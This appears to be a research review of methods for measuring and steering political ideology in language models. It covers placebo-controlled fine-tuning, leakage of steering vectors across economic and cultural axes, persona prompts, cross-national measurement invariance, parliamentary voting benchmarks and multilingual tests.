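A scale based on different behaviour, such as DW-NOMINATE, would be a more independent benchmark. Since party explains most of the variation in both scales, researchers should compare positions within each party, especially for members the two scales place differently. For example, protest votes make some left-wing Democrats look moderate on DW-NOMINATE, but a scale based on co-sponsorship may avoid this because members can decline to co-sponsor a bill they find too weak. Researchers could train a model on such members' statements and see which scale its choices fit better. They could also keep some politicians out of the training data and test whether the model predicts what those politicians sign.

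### Neutral text moves quiz scores too

None of these studies had a placebo like the neutral text that Kamal and colleagues used. They paired each political dataset with a neutral one for the same task:

| Task | Political text | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | News articles | Film reviews |
| Conversation | Voters' chats with language models | General conversations |
| Question answering | Political questions and answers | Mathematics problems |
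| Summarisation | Political news | Scientific papers |

Across the models, tasks and Compass axes, the score shifted significantly from the original model's in 26 of 32 comparisons after neutral training and in 24 of 32 after political training.

Let B be the model's original score, P its score after political training and N its score after neutral training. A before-and-after study measures P − B, which includes any change that neutral training would also cause. Subtracting that change, N − B, leaves P − N as the effect of the political content, so the original score is not needed.

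Training on summaries of political news moved Mistral's economic score by 2.4 points, but training on the placebo, summaries of scientific papers, moved it by 4.3 points in the same direction. Compared with the placebo, the political text therefore had an effect of 1.9 points in the opposite direction, so a study without a placebo would have got the sign of the effect wrong.

Researchers should use several neutral datasets as placebos. Fine-tuning on film reviews moved the same score by only 0.4 points, while fine-tuning on general conversations moved it by 3.9. Each placebo should match the political text in format, length and quantity.

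Political and neutral text produced shifts about equally often, but the size and direction of those shifts often differed. Kamal and colleagues' conclusion that the two kinds of text did not produce different shifts is therefore too strong. In Llama 3, for instance, political and general conversations moved the social score in opposite directions, leaving the two versions 2.25 points apart. The political datasets also weren't selected to favour one side, so the experiment provides little evidence of how far deliberately partisan text would move a model.

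Studies that train a left and a right version in the same way can partly separate the effect of the content from the general effects of training. Any general effect should apply to both versions, so the difference between LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT is good evidence that the content mattered. The difference doesn't show how far the content moved each version, or whether models move more easily in one direction.

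Researchers could also compare the political and neutral versions using measures other than quizzes. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) adds three: how closely a model's text resembles the language of each party in Congress, the viewpoints in its policy recommendations, and its sentiment towards public figures.

### Declining to answer and leaning one way

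Training can also make a model answer questions that it used to decline. Wachter and colleagues fine-tuned their liberal and conservative models on at most a few dozen examples, based on the 12 items of the Social and Economic Conservatism Scale. They then asked for open-ended responses to 105 statements, and another language model classified each response as one of four levels of agreement or as declining to answer. The models declined far less often after fine-tuning.

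| | Original | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% | 3.5% | 12.6% |

Wachter and colleagues used an IRT model to measure the direction of the answers, leaving out refusals. The model estimates a separate threshold for each step from strong agreement to strong disagreement, because the steps may not be equally large. On this scale, the original models fell between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models mostly avoid taking sides and are less ideological than earlier studies suggested.

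This seems a fair description of how the models respond when nobody forces them to choose. But the original GPT-3.5's position rests on few answers, because it took a side on only about eight of the 105 statements each time, compared with more than 100 for its fine-tuned versions. If those eight were mostly statements with broad support, such as the claim that the state should ensure healthcare for children, they would reveal little about its lean on abortion or guns.

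The test also overlaps with the training, because Wachter and colleagues drew on the same conservatism scale for both. They did not fine-tune a copy on neutral examples for comparison, although they cite evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Some of the fall in refusals may therefore be unrelated to the political content of the training. Training another copy on a few dozen non-political examples would show how much. If that copy also began to answer, and its answers leaned left, part of the liberal version's apparent shift would be a lean that the original already had but its refusals hid.

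## Steering when ideology has more than one dimension

A steering vector meant to change a model's views on taxes may also change its views on abortion. A single left-right score can't show this because it combines the two. How much this side effect matters depends on how strongly economic and cultural views correlate among the people the model should resemble.

### Why one axis fits Congress better than voters

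In today's Congress, each party votes together on most subjects, so a member's vote on a tax bill usually predicts their vote on an abortion bill, and one axis can describe both. In the mid-twentieth century, describing votes on different subjects required a second dimension, which NOMINATE can estimate. It mainly reflected civil rights, which divided Northern from Southern Democrats even when they agreed on economic policy. As the parties sorted themselves on race and other social issues, the second dimension added less and less to what the first explained.

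Voters are much less consistent. *Moderates* (Broockman and Lauderdale, 2025) cites standard analyses in which one dimension explains only about 30% of the variation in voters' opinions. Many party systems also need at least two axes, typically an economic one and a cultural one such as GAL-TAN. France's National Front, for example, is commonly called far right but has supported left-leaning economic policies (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*).

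If two axes have equal spread and a correlation of r, the best single axis captures (1 + r)/2 of their variation, so it misses more when the correlation is weaker. If the scores also follow bell curves, the share of people who are left of centre on one axis and right of centre on the other is arccos(r)/π.

| Correlation between the axes | Variation one axis captures | People on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
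| 0.9 | 95% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 40% |

(The 30% figure for voters is lower than any of these because real surveys cover more than two dimensions and individual answers are noisy.)

### Centrists or people with offsetting views

Someone one standard deviation right of centre on economics and one standard deviation left of centre on culture gets the same combined score as someone in the middle on both. Political scientists disagree about which description fits most voters with middling scores.

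In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) argue that many moderates are genuine centrists. They used surveys with more than 280,000 respondents and a statistical model that sorts people into three groups. The first group's answers follow the usual ideal-point formula. The second group holds real opinions that don't fit the left-right axis, and the model assumes that everyone in this group has the same probability of saying yes to a given question. The third group answers at random. About 73% of respondents fell into the first group.

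As a check, Fowler and colleagues looked at questions about abolishing the minimum wage and about raising it to $15 an hour. Within the ideal-point group, people with middle scores were the most likely to take the centrist position of opposing both changes.

Broockman and Lauderdale object that the sorting favours the ideal-point group. That group can include people anywhere along a line, whereas the group with other real opinions has to centre on a single point. If some voters are conservative on economics and liberal on culture, and others are the reverse, the point can cover only one of these sets. The model places the other set near the middle of the line and counts them as moderates. In a simulation where voters' views in 15 policy areas were completely unrelated, the model put about three-quarters of voters in the ideal-point group.

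This objection undermines the 73% figure but not the minimum-wage result, which comes from a more direct measure of a centrist position. So some voters with middling scores are real centrists, but it is unclear how many. Broockman and Lauderdale cite an earlier study by Broockman which found that, on the typical issue, only 18% of voters supported a policy more moderate than both parties' policies.

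The same ambiguity affects steered models, since some unsteered ones already look moderate because their strong positions offset each other. Asking whether a model supports a higher minimum wage won't resolve it, but asking which of five amounts it prefers could. Broockman and Lauderdale also recommend asking the same people the same questions several times, so that researchers can split each answer into three parts:

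y<sub>ijt</sub> = β<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub>) + ν<sub>ij</sub> + ε<sub>ijt</sub>

The first part is what person i's overall ideology predicts for question j. ν is a stable departure from that prediction, such as a conservative's lasting support for abortion rights, and ε is noise that changes each time the question is asked. Repeated surveys of people are expensive, but researchers can ask a language model the same question a hundred times in different words. If ν grows after steering, the vector has changed particular opinions in ways that one axis doesn't describe.

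### A leakage table

To test a vector in several dimensions, researchers can measure every axis after every intervention. They need separate questions for each axis that were not used to build the vector, and a human reference group that has answered them. They can then express each shift in standard deviations of the group's scores. The numbers in this example are invented, and positive values mean a shift to the right.

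| Intervention | Economic axis | Cultural axis |
|---|---|---|
| Economic vector | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Economic persona prompt | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Cultural vector | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Random direction | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Leakage is movement on an axis that the intervention doesn't target. Here the economic vector moves the model 1.0 standard deviation along the economic axis, but also 0.7 along the cultural axis.

If the goal is to change only economic positions, leakage should be zero, and the persona prompt does better than the vector. If the goal is to imitate people who are further right on economics, the cultural axis should move too, because such people also tend to be more conservative on cultural issues. People who are 1.0 standard deviation further right economically are, on average, r standard deviations further right culturally, where r is the correlation between the axes in the reference group. If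 r is 0.7, the economic vector's leakage matches the group and the prompt leaks too little. If r is 0.3, the vector moves the cultural axis 0.4 standard deviations too far.

The correlation between economic and cultural positions is the same in both directions, so if an economic vector and a cultural vector both match the group's correlation, each should affect the other dimension equally. In the example, these effects are 0.7 and 0.3, so at most one of the vectors can match the group.

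Noise in the human answers lowers the observed correlation, which complicates the comparison. If the model's scores are averaged over many runs and contain little noise, the expected leakage is r divided by the reliability of the human economic scores. For example, if the observed r is 0.3 and the reliability is 0.75, the expected leakage is 0.4.

The choice of reference group matters even more. Members of Congress would have a much higher r than voters, so a vector could be faithful to Republican legislators and still exaggerate how conservative economically right-wing voters are on culture. (Their standard deviations differ too, so researchers would have to recalculate the shifts.)

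A correlation also describes differences between people, not what happens when one person changes their mind. Fowler and colleagues cite experiments by Coppock and Green in which changing people's position on one question did not systematically change their positions on related ones. So if the steered model is supposed to simulate a voter who has changed their mind about taxes, leakage should be close to zero.

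*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested steering vectors for moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, on 14 models. It measured their effect on scales that were not used to build the vectors, with predictions based on how those scales are related in people. Answers to a question about political ideology shifted as predicted in only four of the models. The paper attributes this to the noise in a single question and to training that discourages models from stating their politics. A longer political questionnaire would show how much of the failure was due to noise.

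### Separate vectors for four kinds of opinion

Hu and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by building separate vectors for four dimensions from the 8 Values quiz.

| Dimension | Left pole | Right pole |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

They collected 970 news headlines on 17 topics and had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning comments on each. They then built three kinds of vectors from the activations of eight open models: the average difference between left and right comments, the main direction in which those differences vary, and the weights of a linear probe.

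Hu and colleagues checked whether the vectors were separate by measuring their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the vectors for economic equality and civil authority had a similarity of 0.85, which the researchers treat as a confusion between left and right. By layer 28 the similarity had fallen to −0.17, and they conclude that the model separates the concepts in its later layers.

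The two vectors may be similar in early layers simply because the terms that defined their poles overlap. An appendix to the 2025 preprint lists some of these terms, and "regulation" appears under both equality and authority. Early layers tend to reflect the wording of a text more than its meaning.

The labels for the civil dimension are also doubtful. Its topics include guns, and its right pole is authority, but American conservatives usually want less government control of guns. This may be one reason the probes were least accurate on the civil dimension in all eight models.

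The case for four dimensions is stronger for classifying text. Probes trained on a single left-right label did well on comments like those in the training data but less well on statements from the 8 Values quiz and a media-bias quiz, while the separate probes for the four dimensions stayed accurate. Hu and colleagues also ran each probe on statements from all four dimensions. High accuracy on that test would be evidence that the probes don't separate the dimensions, because a purely economic probe should do no better than chance on statements about religion.

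There is much less evidence on steering. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. The model's answer challenged the idea when they steered it left and endorsed it when they steered it right. Slightly stronger steering to the right produced a string of phrases such as "fully support agree agree". All the published examples of steered text concern economic questions, so there is no data on leakage for the other three dimensions.

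The similarity scores can't fill those cells. The value of −0.17 comes from layer 28, but the team steered at layers 15 to 25. Even if two vectors are at right angles where researchers add them, later layers can turn both into the same change in the text. Noise can also make related vectors look separate. Researchers could check for this by building each vector twice, from different halves of the data. If the two economic vectors have a similarity of only 0.2, a similarity of 0.1 between an economic and a cultural vector is weak evidence that the two dimensions are separate.

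### Personas on four axes

Prompts meant to shift a model on one axis can also shift it on others. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues measured this in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, using a 70-statement questionnaire that also has four axes: economic, diplomatic, government (liberty to authority) and society (progress to tradition). They gave it to seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten times with no persona and ten times with each of 12 personas, for a total of 63,700 answers.

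The choice of persona explained 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% in society scores. Differences between the models' average scores explained less than 3% on every axis. Differences in how individual models responded to particular personas explained another 8% on the economic axis and 5% on the society axis.

These percentages depend heavily on the study design, as Bućan and colleagues partly acknowledge. They chose personas to cover the political spectrum, so the personas were bound to explain much of the variance. Sakhawat and colleagues kept the persona fixed and varied the wording, and found that the choice of model explained over 90%. The percentages also don't measure how far the models moved. On the diplomatic axis, personas explained 92% of the variance even though the models stayed much closer to the centre than on the other axes.

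A placebo provides better evidence that political content caused the movement. A neutral 228-word persona moved DeepSeek v3.1 by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, while the four most extreme political personas moved it by an average of 37.8 points.

In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues wrote four personas that each combined an economic position with a position on government, such as an authoritarian capitalist. None of the personas mentioned the society axis, but society scores still varied across them by 32 to 62 points, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 83 points for economic scores. The authoritarian right-wing persona moved every model to the traditional side. The authoritarian left-wing and libertarian right-wing personas left every model on the progressive side, so neither authoritarian nor right-wing positions were enough to move the models across the midpoint without the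 other. A leakage table that tests one vector at a time could miss this effect.

The models also had trouble adopting unusual combinations of positions. When another set of personas named positions on both the economic and society axes, all seven models came closer to the left-progressive and right-traditional corners than to the other two, by an average of 6 to 13 points. The models may have learned that these positions go together, but the questionnaire could also be responsible, because some of its statements count towards more than one axis. Feeding random answers into the scoring formula would show how strongly the axes are related when no ideology is involved. Real voters who are left-wing on economics and traditional on culture could also take the test. If they didn't reach their corner either, that would show that the questionnaire limits the scores.

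### Distance moved and closeness to the target

Whether a model appears easier to steer left or right can depend on how steering is measured. On the economic axis, where 100 is furthest left, the strongest right-wing persona moved the models by 52 points on average and the strongest left-wing one by 38. But the left-wing persona brought them closer to its end of the scale, within about 8 points compared with about 11 for the right-wing persona.

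Bućan and colleagues explain this by noting that most of the models began left of centre, so they had further to go when pushed right. The published figures support this explanation. They imply that the average model started between 54 and 63, and for any starting point in that range, each persona covered roughly 80% of the distance available to it.

The starting point doesn't fully explain the result on the government axis. The models began at about 56 on a scale where 100 is full liberty. The strongest authoritarian persona moved them 50 points, or 89% of the way to the authoritarian end. The strongest libertarian persona moved them 29 points, or 67% of the way to the libertarian end. The models may be easier to push towards authority, or the authoritarian persona may be more forcefully written.

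A model's score without a persona may not reflect a political position. In that condition, the models chose "neutral" for 38% of their answers, and Qwen3.6 Max did so for 82%. Neutral answers pull the score towards the centre, so part of the shift a persona produces may come from the model giving fewer of them.

Leakage also inflates the distance, because Bućan and colleagues calculate it from the economic and society axes together. Five of the seven models were less left-wing on economics with the most extreme left-wing persona than with the milder one below it, but only three of those five also moved a shorter combined distance. In the other two, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max, the society score kept moving while the economic score became less left-wing. Researchers should therefore report the distance moved, the final position and the share of the available distance separately for each axis.

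### When a left-wing cue moves a model right

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues found a clearer failure in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*. They had seven open models answer the Political Compass test as each of 200,000 invented people, then added the words "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" to the descriptions. The table shows the average shift in Compass points. Negative numbers are shifts toward the left on the economic axis and toward the libertarian end of the social axis.

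| Model | Left-libertarian cue: economic | Social | Right-authoritarian cue: economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.68 | −1.25 | +1.42 | +2.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.74 | −0.95 | +4.52 | +3.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.83 | −0.40 | +1.59 | +1.36 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.12 | −1.09 | +1.82 | +1.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.02 | −1.90 | +4.67 | +7.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.90 | −1.89 | +5.20 | +6.87 |
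| Qwen 2.5 72B | −1.77 | −2.35 | +5.55 | +6.88 |

The right-authoritarian cue worked as intended in every model and usually had a larger effect than the left-libertarian cue. Because the models mostly started on the left-libertarian side, they had more room to move right, as in the study by Bućan and colleagues. But lack of room can't explain why the left-libertarian cue moved three of the four small models to the right on economics. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it moved the economic score further right than the right-authoritarian cue did.

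One likely explanation is the word "libertarian", which in American politics usually refers to people who favour free markets. That word might affect a small model's answers much more than "left" does. Because each cue names a position on both axes, the experiment can't separate the intended effect of one word from the unintended effect of the other. Testing "left-wing" and "socially liberal" as separate cues would make it possible to measure each effect on its own.

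Persona descriptions with no added cue also shifted the scores. Personas related to business gave more right-wing economic answers than the average persona, and those related to history gave more left-wing ones. Bernardelle and colleagues traced the differences to a small number of statements, such as those on regulating corporations and selling drinking water. Because a few statements can shift the score on a whole axis, a leakage table should come with results for each statement.

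## Whether the scales hold across countries and languages

The word "left" has different associations in different countries. In the United States, people who place themselves further right on a left-right scale tend to be more socially conservative, with a correlation of +0.51. In Slovakia the correlation is −0.20, so people further right tend to be slightly more socially liberal. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) attributes the reversal to a lasting link between "left" and the former communist regime. A model steered towards American conservatism might therefore strike some Slovaks as left-wing.

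### What comparing two countries requires

Measurement invariance has several levels, and each higher level permits stronger comparisons. In the earlier formula for test answers, X = a + λξ + ε, ξ is the person's position, λ is the question's loading, and a is its intercept.

| Level | What must match between countries | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure (configural) | Which questions belong to which dimension | Whether politics has the same dimensions |
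| Same loadings (metric) | λ for each question, as well as the structure | The size of a shift |
| Same intercepts (scalar) | a for each question, as well as λ and the structure | The positions themselves |

Left-right self-placement fails at the second level as a measure of social conservatism, because it loads positively in the United States and negatively in Slovakia.

When people with the same position answer a question differently depending on their country, psychometricians call it differential item functioning. Suppose the question is whether the state should pay for everyone's health care, and "no" counts as the conservative answer. As invented values for the two-parameter formula for votes, suppose the discrimination is 2 in both the United States and Norway, but the difficulty is 0 in the United States and 2.5 in Norway, where public health care has support across the spectrum.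 Someone at position 1 then says "no" 88% of the time in the United States and 5% of the time in Norway. If researchers scored Norwegian answers with the American values, ordinary Norwegian conservatives would look left-wing, and so would a model that imitated them well.

Some comparisons in steering studies don't require full invariance. If a model answers the same question before and after steering, the intercept cancels and the average change is λ(ξ<sub>after</sub> − ξ<sub>before</sub>). Researchers then need only equal loadings to say that a vector has a larger effect in Norwegian than in English. They also need equal intercepts to say that the steered model ends up further right in Norwegian. Both comparisons assume that the questions work the same way for language models as for people, which researchers have to check separately.

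Some differences in meaning are hard to correct with statistics. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026) places parties in the Middle East and North Africa on several scales, including one from anti-Western to pro-Western. Alignment with the West is a matter of national survival for an Israeli party but a contested ideological choice for an Arab party, so a score of 5 means different things for the two parties.

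Anchoring vignettes, which Gara credits to King and colleagues, address the simpler problem of people using the numbers on a scale differently. Suppose an American and a Dane both place themselves at 6 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), then rate a fictional politician who would raise taxes on the rich to fund free childcare. If the American puts the politician at 2 and the Dane at 5, the American is 4 points to the right of the politician and the Dane only 1. The method assumes that people understand the description the same way and that each person rates the politician by the standard they apply to themselves.

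Vignettes would also be useful within a single country. If steering moves a model's self-placement from 4 to 6 and its rating of the fictional politician from 3 to 5, the model may only be using higher numbers. This is worth checking because steering changed how models classified other people's statements in Zhang's labelling experiment.

### Where economic and cultural conservatism come apart

Ibrahim and colleagues combined nine cross-national survey programmes with 23 national election studies, covering 1.14 million people. They scored people on four dimensions: social liberalism, economic left-right, democratic commitment and anti-elite sentiment. They then calculated how strongly social and economic conservatism correlate within each of the 83 countries with enough data.

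The correlation between social conservatism and right-wing economic views was +0.70 in the United States, the highest of any country, followed by +0.46 in Canada and +0.44 in Germany. The median across countries was −0.015, and only 19 countries exceeded +0.1. In Austria it was −0.47, so socially conservative people there tended to be left-wing on economics. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for reversed coding of the Austrian questions, which could have explained this result, and found no sign of it.

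These correlations imply that a steering vector should have very different effects in different countries. If a vector moves a model one standard deviation to the right on economics, and the model is meant to resemble people with those economic views, its cultural positions should move 0.70 standard deviations to the right in the United States, barely move in the median country, and move 0.47 standard deviations to the left in Austria. Members of Congress combine economic and cultural conservatism even more consistently than American voters, so a vector trained on their scores would probably move both sets of positions to the right everywhere, which would make the model resemble an unusual kind of voter in Austria.

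The near-zero correlations are less certain than the extreme ones. Many countries' economic scores are based on very few questions, which makes them noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. Ibrahim and colleagues corrected for average noise, which hardly changed the median correlation, but this correction is too small for the countries with the worst data. Their model also gives each question the same weight everywhere, which would add noise if, for example, a question about divorce measured social conservatism better in one region than in another. But random noise can't turn a positive correlation into a strongly negative one, and the Austrian scores are based on a median of twelve social and ten economic questions per person.

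Some countries' main divisions may not appear on either the economic or the social axis. Of the 81 countries with data on all four dimensions, 39 were most divided over democratic commitment or anti-elite sentiment. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of Iraq, which ranks near the bottom of the world for disagreement on social and economic questions but at the 93rd percentile for disagreement over anti-elite sentiment. They advise caution about such rankings because the social questions work differently across regions. A steering test for Iraq that covered only economic and social questions could miss much of what people there disagree about.

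Czech politics shows how parties can line up differently from the American pattern. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, described 3,880 Czech survey respondents to four OpenAI models and asked how likely each person was to have voted for each party in 2021. In GPT-4o's predictions, support for the centrist populist party ANO correlated positively with support for both the far-right SPD (0.65) and the Communists (0.53), and negatively with support for the liberal alliance of the Pirates and the Mayors (−0.81). These correlations don't follow a line from left to right, though they reflect which parties attract similar people rather than which have similar policies.

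Neruda and colleagues also compared the distances between parties in these predictions with those in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES). GPT-4o's map matched the survey best, with only the centre-right Spolu coalition visibly out of place. The researchers rotated and rescaled the maps to fit, so the match reflects the parties' positions relative to one another, not where each falls on an axis. Even so, GPT-4o seems to have learned a good deal about the Czech party system. Researchers could therefore build a steering vector from Czech parties' positions and compare its direction with one learned from Congress.

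### Voting in three European parliaments

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and colleagues ask models to vote on motions from national parliaments, which avoids importing an American scale. The models see only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often contains persuasive language. They vote "for" or "against", and on Spanish motions they can also "abstain".

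| | Netherlands | Norway | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motions | 2,701 | 10,584 | 2,480 |
| Years | 2022–2024 | 2018–2024 | 2016–2025 |
| Parties | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Where the models land | Centre-left on economics, in the middle on culture | Near Labour and the parties to its left | Between the moderate left and the centre, closest to the Socialists and two Catalan parties |

To turn votes into CHES positions, Chen and colleagues use partial least squares, which finds combinations of votes that vary closely with the parties' expert scores. A motion that splits the parties along an axis gets a large weight, and one that passes unanimously gets none. The result is a formula for each axis,

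position = c + Σ b<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>

where x<sub>j</sub> is +1 for a vote in favour of motion j and −1 for a vote against, b<sub>j</sub> is the motion's weight and c is a constant. Chen and colleagues estimate the weights from the parties alone, then apply them to the models' votes.

They tested the formula by leaving out one party at a time and predicting its position from the others. The votes accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the expert scores. This range covers both the economic and GAL-TAN (cultural) axes in all three countries, without a separate figure for each axis. The fit is impressive for so few parties, but it shows only that the formula works for parties, which vote with a discipline that language models may lack.

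As on the roll-call scales, erratic voting can hide a model's slant. Here it does so by pulling the model's position towards the constant c. Suppose a model that flips a coin on every motion lands at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. A model that copies a party at 1 on a random half of the motions and flips a coin on the rest will then land at 3 on average. It would look moderate, although the votes it doesn't decide by coin flip are as radical as the party's.

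In the Netherlands, the models scored between 5 and 6 on GAL-TAN, close to moderate parties such as the Christian Democrats and far from the progressive parties, which scored between 1 and 2. But when Chen and colleagues counted matching votes, the models agreed most with left-wing and progressive parties. Erratic voting may explain this discrepancy. So may a tendency to vote "for", which would raise a model's agreement with whichever parties support the most motions. Plotting two artificial voters on the map, one that votes at random and one that always votes "for", would show how much each tendency matters.

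In Spain, the models form a nearly straight diagonal line across the map. The formula would produce such a line if the same pattern of votes largely determined both coordinates. If so, a steered model that changed only its economic votes could appear to move on culture too. Researchers should therefore report results for economic and cultural motions separately, alongside the map.

Chen and colleagues also told the models that a motion came from a particular party and measured how much their support changed. Most models became less supportive when the named party was on the right, and this effect was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Tests of steering should therefore leave party names out, as the main test does.

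This study did not steer any of its models, and most were small or are now old, such as Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. But the benchmarks could test steering with few changes. They would show whether a "conservative" vector moves a model towards the Dutch Christian Democrats, the far-right PVV or no Dutch party.

### Steering in other languages

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* tests whether a vector built from English text works in other languages. The researchers first gave seven models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages. Larger models mostly gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, but answers in Slovenian, Turkish, Polish and Persian often departed from this pattern. In Turkish, for example, the smaller Aya Expanse model scored in the authoritarian right quadrant.

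They then steered Llama 3.1 8B in English, French, Romanian, Slovenian and Turkish. The vectors came from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts, and the researchers added them to 256 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. They report that the Compass scores moved in the intended direction in all five languages. However, they show the shifts only as points on a plot, so the sizes are hard to compare between languages.

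Steering also made many answers unusable. The table shows the average number per questionnaire at a strength of α = 25.

| Language | Before steering | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

The questionnaire has 62 statements, so the model lost more than half of its answers under liberal steering in Turkish. (If the figure is a percentage, as the paper describes similar figures elsewhere, the loss would be about a third.) The researchers suggest that results differ between languages because Llama has seen different amounts of training text in each. That can't be the whole explanation, because Meta lists French but not Slovenian among the languages Llama 3.1 supports, and the model lost far fewer answers in Slovenian than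 in French.

Missing answers can also shift the score. The scoring formula adds up a weight for each answer, rescales the total and adds a constant of 0.38 on the economic axis and 2.41 on the social axis. If missing answers add nothing to the total, a model that answers no questions lands slightly to the right and clearly on the authoritarian side. The paper doesn't explain how missing answers were scored. If they added nothing, the loss of answers under conservative steering in Romanian would tend to move a left-libertarian model in the intended direction even if its remaining answers stayed the same. Comparing only the statements the model answered both before and after steering would remove this effect.

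The experiment shows that an English vector can change quiz answers in other languages. It doesn't show movement on any national party scale, since the researchers didn't compare the steered model with Turkish, Romanian or French parties. They describe the Compass as less English-centric than American scales, but acknowledge that it is Western-centric and may fit other cultures poorly. A good next step would be to steer a model in Dutch, Norwegian or Spanish and have it vote on the motions Chen and colleagues collected.

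### Language or translation

Even without steering, a model's score can change a lot with the language of the test. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French. GPT-3.5 moved toward the center on the economic axis, from −5.7 in English to −0.9 in French, while GPT-4o moved away from the center on the social axis, from −5.3 to −7.7. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, although some of those models were nearly tied.

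A model may answer the official French and English versions of a questionnaire differently because it learned from different text in each language, or because some translated statements are stronger, milder or about something slightly different. Comparing the answers can't separate these two effects.

To narrow this down, Levy Yeyati and colleagues replaced the official Spanish and French versions with machine translations. In a separate test, they reworded the questionnaire in all three languages by translating it into German and back. The table shows how far right GPT-3.5 moved on the economic axis relative to English.

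| | Official version | Machine translation | Reworded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| French | 4.8 | 5.6 | 2.6 |

Across all five models, the official version produced 13 differences between languages that didn't depend on a few particular statements. With the machine translations, 12 of them kept their direction and remained robust. The official translators' choices therefore can't account for most of the pattern. But wording clearly matters too. Rewording the English questionnaire moved four models' economic scores by between 0.9 and 2.5 points, as much as many of the differences between languages. (The two sets of answers came from separate sessions, so wording may not be the only cause.)

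Two translations can agree with each other and still both differ from the original in meaning. The French word "libéral", for instance, suggests free markets much more than "liberal" does in American English, but two translators could both choose it. A better check would be to have bilingual people answer both the original and the translation. If their scores stayed the same while the model's changed, the translation would be a less likely cause of the change.

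Other studies have found smaller differences between languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite work by Weeber and colleagues, who tested six models on 239 statements from voting guides in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences. Training the models on political preferences in English shifted their answers almost uniformly in all five languages. In the Swiss referendum study, GPT-5.4 almost always voted the same way in all four national languages. The size of the differences seems to depend on the model and the questions, and it may be smaller between closely related languages.

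A stable difference between languages is harmless for steering as long as researchers compare each language with its own baseline. A bigger problem is an intervention that works differently in each language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found signs of this with prompts. Qwen 2.5 showed no robust difference between languages without a persona, but when they told it to answer as a supporter of particular Argentine political movements, robust differences appeared for four of the five personas. Testing an unsteered model in several languages therefore doesn't establish that a steered one will behave consistently across them.

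### Evidence for a common scale

A common scale across countries may be more realistic for some subjects than for others. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated each question's discrimination separately in five world regions to check whether the same questions worked well in each. The median correlation between regions was 0.91 for anti-elite sentiment and 0.57 for economic left-right, but only 0.28 for social liberalism. They recommend using the social scores to rank countries, but not to measure the distances between them. The cultural half of the left-right divide, which steering studies often target, is therefore particularly hard to compare across countries.

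The choice of questionnaire also matters within a country. Estimates for the same national population differed by up to 0.7 standard deviations between survey programmes, but by only about 0.1 when the same questions were repeated in the next wave. Researchers who want to measure a steering effect of half a standard deviation therefore need to keep the questions fixed. They can do this with the common scale because its question parameters are public. Kaufman and colleagues have already used the scale to place 65 language models, and steered versions could answer the same questions.

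In regions without good expert surveys, several language models could jointly rate parties or steered text. Gara had nine models from eight laboratories place 80 parties in 15 countries on up to 16 scales, each running from −10 to 10. The models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Gara stresses that this shows consistency, not accuracy, since the models learned from overlapping text and may share an outlook drawn from English-language media. The only human ratings available for comparison are by Gara, who also wrote the scoring instructions.

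On a scale from opposing to supporting the regime, five of the nine models placed the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham at −9 or −10, and the other four placed it between 7 and 8. The models agreed that the group had overthrown one government and formed the next, but differed on which of the two was "the regime". The median score is −9, but it would have been about 7 if one of the five had taken "the regime" to mean the other government, so Gara reports such cases as a range. A steered model's score could shift just as far because it interpreted "the regime" differently, even if its politics stayed the same.

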